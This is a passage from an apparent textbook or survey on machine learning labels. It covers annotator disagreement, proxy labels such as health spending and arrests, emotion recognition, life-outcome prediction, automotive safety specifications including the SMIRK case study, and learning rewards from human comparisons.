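L = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

The loss is smallest, at 0.67, when p = 0.6. At p = 0.99 it rises to 1.85, so training discourages unwarranted confidence. If training uses only the majority label, the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1.

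Networks trained on single labels do not reliably learn the spread of people's answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the probabilities from the language model BERT with the ratings they had collected, using only pairs for which BERT's top answer matched the majority's. The two distributions differed by 0.37 on their measure, while chance variation would have produced a difference of about 0.03.

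A website owner who knows the spread of opinion still has to decide which comments to delete, but can choose a threshold, such as removing anything that at least 30 per cent of people would find toxic, instead of accepting the 50 per cent built into a majority vote. Measuring the spread this way still counts all annotators equally, although a comment that insults one group may matter more to its members.

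### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the system's owner decide whose answers count. A network learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The owner then describes a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their answers and combines the results into a verdict. It can also show how the jurors' predicted answers split.

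Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge toxic comments. The share of non-white members in their juries was 2.9 times as high as among the original dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the program's decisions. Its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same answer.

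Jury learning is most useful where a decision affects some people much more than others and few of those people were among the annotators. It makes the choice of whose views count visible and easy to change, whereas with a majority vote the result depends on who signed up to annotate. But it cannot show that a particular jury is the right one. The 14 per cent figure measures how much the choice of jury matters, not how much the decisions improved. The jurors' answers are also predictions, because nobody has asked the real people about the new comment.

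### Whether language models reproduce the spread

In many datasets, including those of people's choices between two chatbot answers, few items are labeled by more than one person, so developers would like language models to predict how people's labels would vary. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, tested this on natural language inference. They sampled a model's answers many times and, separately, recorded the probability it gave each answer. With both methods, the models failed to match the variation in human labels, and they did worst where people disagreed most. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) objects that a mismatch in the instructions may have held the models back, and that the study did not examine reasoning.

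The latest Learning With Disagreements contest, in 2025, gave systems more help by letting them use the annotators' earlier answers. Fifteen teams predicted either the spread of answers or each named annotator's answer. The table shows the errors in predicting individual annotators' answers. These are error rates for irony and inference, and average distances as a percentage of the rating scale for the other two tasks.

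| Task | Annotators | Best system | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Inference | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

The largest gains came on the tasks with only four annotators, who had also written explanations that the systems could read. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than the simple baseline. That team's predictions of the spread were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a program that predicted the same spread every time.

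Large language models took the first two places overall, so they can reproduce part of the spread in people's answers when they have examples of each person's answers. In the winning system, those examples helped a great deal, but details such as age and gender added almost nothing. A smaller network based on BERT was best at predicting individuals' answers on both four-annotator tasks.

Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore did not measure how well a system predicts the views of people absent from the training data, who would make up most users of a real website.

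## From 2017: when the recorded label is not what was wanted

Labels can be accurate and consistent but still record the wrong thing, as when a hospital records what it spent on a patient instead of how much care the patient needed. A label that records one quantity in place of the one people want is called a proxy label. A held-out test cannot reveal this problem, because the test labels record spending too.

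### Constructs and measurements

Social scientists often study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, and call them constructs. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair software come from confusing a construct with its measurement. Every measurement depends on assumptions about how it relates to the construct. Developers who use spending as the label for medical need assume that the same amount is spent on people with equal needs.

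Even height, which people can observe, requires some assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would remove the random errors and leave the exaggeration.

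A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when what it is meant to measure has not changed. A model that judged teachers by changes in their students' test scores gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It added up a claimant's wages over a month that began on the date of the claim, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The developers could have found this by moving the start date and checking whether the answer changed.

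The other check is validity, or how well the measurement captures the construct. A perfectly reliable measurement can have poor validity, as the best-known study of a proxy label shows.

### Spending as a label for medical need

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as nurse visits, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so software helps choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used program at a large hospital. The program gave each patient a risk score by predicting the cost of their care, and the hospital automatically considered the top 3 per cent for the extra help. The program did not use race as an input.

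The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At any given score, the two groups later cost about the same, so the program was doing what its builders trained it to do. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients at the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses. Black patients had less access to care, and cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

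Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the program selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would be 46.5 per cent if Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

They then trained new programs on the same records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the patients in the top 3 per cent when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the program's manufacturer on records of about 3.7 million patients across the country. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they judged each alternative label by how much it reduced the number of extra conditions Black patients had compared with White patients at the same score. A label that combined health with cost reduced that number by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

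The new label is a better proxy than spending, but it still has the same fault to a lesser degree. A condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are.

A small example shows how the disparity arises. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but patients in group A cost $2,000 a year for each chronic condition and patients in group B cost 70 per cent of that, or $1,400. A programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000. The level of illness needed to qualify is then

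- group A: 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 conditions
- group B: 10,000 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 7.1 conditions

Whatever the cut-off, members of group B have to be about 1.43 (1/0.7) times as ill as members of the other group to qualify. More data would make the predictions of spending more precise, but even a program that predicted every bill exactly would still require group B to be sicker.

A gap in spending can produce a much larger gap in access to the programme, because few people are ill enough to be near the cut-off. Suppose that in both groups the share of people whose illness exceeds level x is e^(−x/2). A 30 per cent gap in spending then means that 8.2 per cent of group A qualify but only 2.8 per cent of group B, almost a threefold difference.

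Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, each a matter of degree. The table applies them to spending as a measure of need. The entries for convergent and hypothesis validity extend their reasoning to this case.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Spending as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since very ill people tend to cost a lot |
| Content | Does it capture the whole construct and nothing else? | No, it also reflects access to care |
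| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the construct? | Only in part, and agreement with another cost-based score would prove little |
| Discriminant | Does it vary with other things only as much as it should? | No, it gives Black patients lower scores than their health warrants |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it does not include? | Not equally, since health differs by race at the same predicted cost |
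| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | Poorly, since it understates known racial differences in health |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sicker Black patients miss out on help |

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) claims that a conventional validity check would have accepted spending as a measure because it reliably reflects how much care people use. That would be true only if the construct being checked were the use of care. The programme was for people with the greatest need, and spending fails several of the tests as a measure of need.

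### Arrests, sales and other proxies

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, found proxies throughout a group of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They studied eight such systems, including these:

| System | What its users want to know | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | The risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Another arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
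| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is at risk of maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals within two years |
| Upstart | Whether a borrower is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether someone is at risk of suicide | Whether someone assessed the person as being at high risk |

An employer who wants to predict job performance faces the same difficulty. The number of sales is easy to record, but it does not measure whether the salesperson was polite to customers or helped colleagues. Students' ratings of their tutors are also easy to collect, but they are notoriously biased.

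Replacing one proxy with another can exchange one error for another. Arrest records include people who did nothing wrong and omit crimes that the police never discovered. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) therefore uses convictions as its label, so that nearly everyone with a positive label did commit another crime, but it concedes that convictions miss even more crimes. Convictions also depend on where the police look. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but the police patrol one twice as heavily, more of its offenders will reach court.

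### Emotions read from faces

In emotion recognition, the proxy can be hard to notice because it seems so natural. Companies have sold software that labels faces as angry, happy or sad. Customers want to know what a person feels, but the labels record how the face looks to an annotator. Annotators may well agree that someone scowling in a photograph looks angry, and a network can learn to reproduce their answers, whether or not the person is angry.

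Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. However, the review found three problems:

- **Limited reliability.** People express the same emotion with different facial movements.
- **Lack of specificity.** The same movement can express different emotions, or none. Someone who scowls may be concentrating.
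- **Limited generalisability.** Researchers have not sufficiently accounted for the effects of culture and context.

A face can therefore carry real information without being a good basis for a judgement about one person. Suppose people are angry 5 per cent of the time, and scowl in 30 per cent of their angry moments and 10 per cent of the others. The chance that a scowling person is angry is

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.14.

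A person who is scowling is almost three times as likely to be angry as a person whose expression is unknown, but a program that labelled every scowl "angry" would still be wrong 86 per cent of the time. The program would score 100 per cent if it were tested against labels from annotators who also call every scowl angry.

Later studies support both the idea that faces carry information about emotion and the idea that expressions vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. People also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos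 of people's reactions and reports 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. That is good evidence that faces reveal something about emotion, but average differences over thousands of videos do not make it safe to infer what one employee feels in a meeting.

European lawmakers accepted much of this criticism. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The act's preamble cites the same three shortcomings as Barrett and colleagues.

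### Outcomes that the records do not determine

Even when a label is close to what people want, a program can fail because the inputs do not contain enough information to predict it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported a contest in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including children's school grades and whether a family would face eviction. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark.

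Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, followed up the predictions of grades. The teams had 12,942 facts about each child from birth to age 9, and the grades of 2,121 children at age 15 for training. The contest scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of always giving the average),

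which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a program that always gives the training average. The best team scored 0.19. Since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9, its typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller than the error from giving every child the average grade.

Accuracy would hide this failure for a rare outcome such as eviction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) reports that eviction occurs in 6 per cent of the training data, so a program that always predicted "no eviction" would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

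Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected error into two parts. If X stands for the recorded facts, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²].

The first part is irreducible error, which exists because people with identical records have different outcomes. The second is learning error, which comes from the gap between the prediction and the average outcome for people with that record. Suppose half the children with a certain record have a grade average of 2.0 and the other half 4.0. The best single prediction is 3.0, which has a mean squared error of 1. A program that predicts 2.5 has a mean squared error of 1.25, of which 1 is irreducible and 0.25 is learning error.

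To find out where the errors came from, the team interviewed 40 of the families. A boy called Charles (the names are pseudonyms) had a predicted average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. A girl called Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 but an actual average of 1.25. In the survey at age 9, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but that answer didn't capture the physical fights she described in her interview.

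More children's records would reduce the learning error but would not have made Charles's term in the basement predictable. More facts about each child could reduce the irreducible error, but they would also make learning harder. Even if every fact were a yes/no answer, 12,942 of them would allow far more combinations than there are people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues studied only one outcome. They expect better predictions over very short periods and where an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the later one.

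Poor predictability and a proxy label need different remedies. A held-out test reveals poor predictability, and builders can respond by recording better information, predicting over a shorter period or giving up. But a program trained on a proxy label can score very well on the same test. One that predicted every hospital bill correctly would do so even if bills were a poor measure of illness. To discover the fault, somebody has to measure the intended quantity in another way, as Obermeyer and colleagues did by counting illnesses.

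### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use "predictive optimization" to mean making decisions about individuals based on machine predictions of their future. They argue that its developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but that it tends to fail on all three. Their seven objections include proxy labels and poor predictability.

Another problem is that a correct prediction may not indicate what to do. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring will not help if the student is moving to another city. Past decisions also affect the data. One program learned that asthma patients had a lower risk of returning to hospital, because doctors had often put them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. Using the program to decide who could do without that treatment would have endangered those patients.

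A program can also perform worse outside the place where it was developed. The company Epic said its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, a 2021 study measured its score at 0.63. People may also change their behaviour to suit a program, and those it harms may have no practical way to appeal.

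The objection about fairness is partly mathematical. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 defendants, 60 per cent of those rated "high risk" and 20 per cent of those rated "low risk" are arrested again, so that the score means the same in both groups.

| | Rated high risk | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Of these, rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 20 (33%) |
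| Group 2 | 20 | 28 | 72 | 8 (11%) |

Among people who are not arrested again, those in group 1 are three times as likely to have had a high-risk rating. When groups have different arrest rates, an imperfect score cannot in general have both the same meaning and the same error rates for each group. Critics of COMPAS emphasised that its error rates differed between Black and White defendants, while its developer replied that its scores meant the same for both. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were measuring different ideas of fairness, so the dispute was about values and no calculation could settle it.

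Wang and colleagues want developers to have to justify such systems, instead of critics having to prove harm each time. Their 2023 draft calls the systems "presumptively illegitimate", but their published 2024 abstract says that the problems cause predictive optimisation to fail on its own terms. They checked seven objections against eight systems, and in 34 of the 56 combinations they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute largely to secrecy and a lack of research. These gaps in the evidence support their demand that developers publish more, but they are weaker support for a verdict on every system.

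### The comparison with judges

A flawed prediction may still be better than the decisions people make now. The best-known evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail decisions in New York City by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. According to Lundberg and colleagues, the paper estimates that replacing judges with a machine learning model could reduce the number of people held before trial by 40 per cent, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. The model predicted failure to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law, so its label was unusually close to the legal criterion.

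The MIT economist Ashesh Rambachan later examined 758,027 pretrial detention decisions in the city. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his finding that the decisions of at least 32 per cent of judges were inconsistent with maximising expected utility, meaning that no consistent set of priorities, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain them. Rambachan stresses that an algorithm would not necessarily be better, because that depends on the goals of the justice system.

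The bail studies give a strong reason not to reject a program merely because it makes mistakes. They are less effective against the objection about proxies, because they compare judges and programs mainly by the recorded outcome. A judge who releases a risky defendant because nobody else can look after the defendant's children has made a mistake by that measure, but perhaps not by the judge's own. There are also alternatives to machine learning besides existing human judgement. Wang and colleagues point to simple formulas that are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks, and to lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

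Some of the leading supporters of prediction take the problem of proxies seriously. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote both the bail study and the study of health spending. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) warns that builders often predict behaviour when they want to know what people think. For example, a website predicts clicks to learn its users' preferences, although people can click mindlessly. Supporters and critics of prediction therefore agree about more than the title *Against Predictive Optimization* suggests. Wang and colleagues are right to put the burden of proof on developers when a decision can deprive someone of freedom or medical care. But developers should be able to meet that burden by showing that their system improves on current decisions, judged by more than the label it was trained to predict.

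Some health systems still select patients by predicted cost. UCLA's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* describes a care programme for which software picks about 250 out of about 480,000 patients each month. In December 2024 UCLA's health system introduced a new way of enrolling patients on one type of insurance plan, and it is now evaluating a cost prediction model. The programme aims to reduce the use of care, so predicted cost is closer to what UCLA wants than it would be in a programme for the sickest patients. However, a nurse cannot necessarily reduce the costs of a patient whose predicted costs are high, and ill people who get little care may still receive low scores.

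## From 2017: writing partial specifications for safety-critical systems

A carmaker has to argue that a pedestrian detector is safe before selling the car, whereas a hospital can change a program's label after researchers find fault with it. The carmaker's argument usually needs a specification.

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, engineers start from hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely. They set a safety goal for each hazard and turn the goals into requirements, first for the system and then for each piece of software. They check each stage against the one before. The finished argument, called a safety case, lets a reader trace the software's behaviour back to the hazards it should prevent. This method requires a complete statement of what each component must do, which nobody can write for a pedestrian detector.

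Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, checked which of the standard's software requirements machine learning could meet. They argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for the missing specification. A rule such as "pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall" applies to every picture a camera could take, but a training set covers only the pictures in it. Those pictures may not be representative, and they often include few of the most dangerous situations, which tend to be rare. Conditions on the road can also change after training.

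### How much of the standard still applies

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's methods for checking software would remain usable. They gave each method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it only recommends it, and computed

score = total weight of the usable methods / total weight of all the methods.

Suppose the standard highly recommends two methods and recommends two others, and one method of each kind is usable. The score is then (2 + 1)/(2 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. The table gives scores averaged over the standard's four levels of risk. Verification includes inspecting the design and code, while testing means running the software.

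| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can follow the program's logic | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot follow the logic | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has neither a specification nor logic that people can follow. The table omits this case, but its scores presumably could not exceed the lower figure in each column, 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores count methods, not the faults each would catch, so losing half the methods does not necessarily mean missing half the faults.

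Salay and Czarnecki's first remedy is to avoid machine learning wherever a programmer can write the rule. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but they think engineers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and meet it with radar or laser sensors. The second requirement is stricter, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. It is enough when the car only has to avoid hitting things, but not when a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose between hitting a person and hitting a bin.

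### Rules that cover part of the task

Where learning is necessary, Salay and Czarnecki would require the strongest partial specification that engineers can write. It has a precondition and a postcondition. Whenever an input I meets the precondition, the program's answer F(I) must meet the postcondition. For a pedestrian detector, the specification could include these kinds of rule:

- **Necessary conditions.** If the program answers "pedestrian", the object must be less than 8 feet tall.
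- **Sufficient conditions.** If an object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, connected in the right way, and is standing, the program must answer "pedestrian".
- **Invariances.** Some changes to the picture, such as moving everything one pixel to the right or adding snow, must not change the answer. If g is the change, F(g(I)) = F(I).
- **Equivariances.** Some changes must alter the answer in a particular way, so that F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). If the program draws a box around a pedestrian, moving the picture ten pixels to the right should move the box by the same amount.
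- **Context.** A figure in a shop window doesn't count, because it may be a mannequin.

A computer can check the height rule if the car's sensors measure height. The rule about legs and arms is much harder, because "leg" and "arm" have no complete definition either. The rules can also have exceptions. A tall adult with another adult on their shoulders might exceed 8 feet, and enough snow would hide a pedestrian completely.

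Some kinds of rules, even if perfect, would allow a useless program. A program that always answered "no pedestrian" would satisfy the height rule and every invariance. A sufficient condition would require the program to detect the pedestrians that the condition describes, but the program could still miss all the others. Engineers therefore also need to set a maximum error rate, and they can measure the program's error rate only with labelled examples.

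Partial specifications are still useful. Engineers can use them in training, by adding artificial snow to pictures and keeping the labels, or in design, by choosing a convolutional network because it handles changes of position well. The car can also use them while driving. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when the detector is uncertain whether an object is a pedestrian, the car could treat it as one if it is less than 8 feet tall. This makes the car cautious around bins and bollards only in doubtful cases, and it gives no protection when the detector is confident and wrong.

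### Data as part of the specification

Delseny and colleagues would treat the dataset as part of the specification. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, develop a similar idea at the car-parts maker DENSO. They propose using the test data as the requirements and the training data as the design. Developers would first describe the conditions in which the car will operate, then collect test pictures to match, instead of splitting existing pictures into a training set and a test set.

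In their example, 40 per cent of the test data comes from fine days, 30 per cent from fine nights, 20 per cent from rainy days and 10 per cent from rainy nights. The detector must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent at night. If pedestrians are divided among the conditions in the same way as the pictures, these targets amount to

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85% = 88%

overall. A detector that recognised 95 per cent by day and 77.5 per cent at night would also score 88 per cent, but it would fail the requirement for night driving. Separate targets thus prevent good results in easy conditions from hiding bad ones in hard conditions.

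But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of 1,469 things that can go wrong for computer vision.

Salay and Czarnecki also want written requirements for the data, so the disagreement with them is smaller than it first appears. They would require more examples of the riskiest situations, to make the error rate lowest there. This suits training data better than test data meant to estimate the error rate on the road.

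A requirement that 10 per cent of the pictures show rainy nights is easy to check by counting, but it does not ensure that those pictures are typical of rainy nights. Delseny and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a sample represents real-world conditions without knowing how often each condition occurs.

Engineers also report difficulty specifying training data. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on critical systems, mostly for cars and telecommunications. One recalled an instruction to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another didn't know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten said they lacked requirements for data variety or criteria for deciding when a dataset was complete.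 The study is too small to show how common these problems are, but its participants included a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager, whose jobs involve answering such questions.

### SMIRK, a braking system for a simulated road

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a small system, including its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly filter, checks whether the object resembles the training data. A few handwritten rules then check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair.

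The team limited the operating conditions to keep the task manageable. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The requirements therefore do not cover someone lying in the road.

Under the data requirements, the pictures had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle, and the box around each pedestrian could be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. The team used eight simulated people, including a child and a road worker, in 616 scenarios each. They put three of the eight in the training data and kept three others for a final test by engineers who had not developed the network. The final test also included cubes and pyramids, for which the car should not brake.

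| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone failed the requirement on false detections, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. The filter rejected all the pyramids and cubes, but it also made the system miss almost 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the filter met every requirement. However, they used a limit of 3 per cent for the last row, whereas the written requirement is that 99 per cent of runs must pass, which the system did not achieve.

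Across all distances, the filter added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were pictures of men. The only man in the final test was the road worker, and the training data contained no road workers. The filter apparently rejected him because he looked different from the pedestrians in that data. A real system with this fault would be dangerous, since road workers spend much of their time near traffic.

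False detections are also an imperfect measure of needless braking. The team counted a detection as false if the overlap between the network's box and the correct box was less than half of the total area the two boxes covered. Many of the false detections were therefore distant children whom the network had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, so even immediate braking was too late. The system did not brake for any of the simple shapes. The team chose the 25 encounters from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, direction and other factors, and reports that they include every pair of values. But 25 encounters cannot include every pair, because six types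 of pedestrian and five directions already make 30.

SMIRK is good evidence that engineers can write detailed requirements for a learned component and that doing so exposes faults. It is weaker evidence about real roads, as Borg and colleagues acknowledge. The simulator contained only the objects that the team put there, and it labelled every pixel of every pedestrian automatically, so nobody had to decide whether a doubtful case was a pedestrian.

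### Standards since 2022

ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, but a pedestrian detector can miss someone even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 has covered such failures since 2022. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adds guidance for AI in cars. According to ISO, it focuses mainly on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

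The new document treats data much as the 2021 white paper recommended. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers derive a dataset's requirements from the operating conditions and the system's safety requirements, then check properties such as completeness and independence. A dataset without night pictures is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Training and test sets are not independent if they contain neighbouring frames of the same video, because the network will have seen almost the same picture in training.

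The standard gives less help with choosing an acceptable error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for its parts. They have not done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a person to take over when asked. The SMIRK team also did not derive its 93 per cent target from an acceptable number of injuries. They took it from an example in published guidance and checked that it worked in the simulator.

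*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that engineers may need to adjust the safety requirements if the AI system cannot meet them. Restricting where the car may drive is a reasonable adjustment, but it is harder to defend allowing more errors, as in SMIRK's results, which allowed 3 per cent instead of 1.

Aviation is further behind. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a standard in development, ED-324/ARP6983, and says that following it is expected to count as compliance with EASA's future rules. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described a mismatch between existing aviation standards, which are written for development in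 fixed, documented stages, and machine learning, in which developers repeatedly revise the data and the model.

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas about data into legal duties. For high-risk systems, datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. This wording allows for imperfect datasets, but developers still face the question that Heyn's engineers could not answer. The EU has to take these duties into account when it writes safety rules for cars and aircraft, but they do not apply directly to those industries.

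### Evidence from driverless cars

Companies that operate driverless cars can also measure what happens on the road. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data, while Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles autonomously. Tesla's data is weaker evidence about driverless cars, because a person was there to prevent accidents.

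By the RAND calculation, Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths, but injuries are more common. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The company studied its own cars, and the result depends on how well its estimate for human drivers fits the roads and conditions where the cars drove.

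This kind of evidence avoids much of the specification problem, because investigators don't need a rule for recognising people in pictures to record that a car injured someone. But they can collect it only after the cars are on the road. Before releasing a new version, engineers still have to rely on requirements and tests like SMIRK's.

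## 2017 to 2026: human comparisons, automatic checks and rubrics

The methods described so far need somebody to record a right answer, such as a box around each pedestrian. For some tasks people cannot supply one, such as how much force a one-legged robot should apply at each joint to do a backflip. It is also unclear what formula would reward a good backflip. But people can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. Since 2017 researchers have used judgements like this to train systems on the systems' own attempts.

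The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number called a reward for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The rules of the game of Go provide the reward because they determine who won, but somebody has to design a reward for a backflip.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second network, the reward model, to supply the reward. Three processes ran side by side:

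- The robot moved around in a simulator, and training adjusted its controlling network to raise the reward that the reward model predicted.
- A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
- The reward model learned to predict the person's choices.

To turn scores into predicted choices, the team used the Bradley-Terry formula. If s_A and s_B are the total rewards that the model gives to clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

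P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)).

If two attempts have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored attempt a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so the comparisons teach the model which attempts are better but not how good any of them is.

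The loss is −ln P for the clip the person chose, as in image recognition with the two clips as the categories. If A scores 1 more than B, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. To allow for slips, the team also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted probability can never exceed 95 per cent, however large the gap in scores.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye because no formula existed to score them.

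"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also covers tasks that do have a reward formula, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure its progress. On eight simulated robotics tasks, learning from 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as learning from the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

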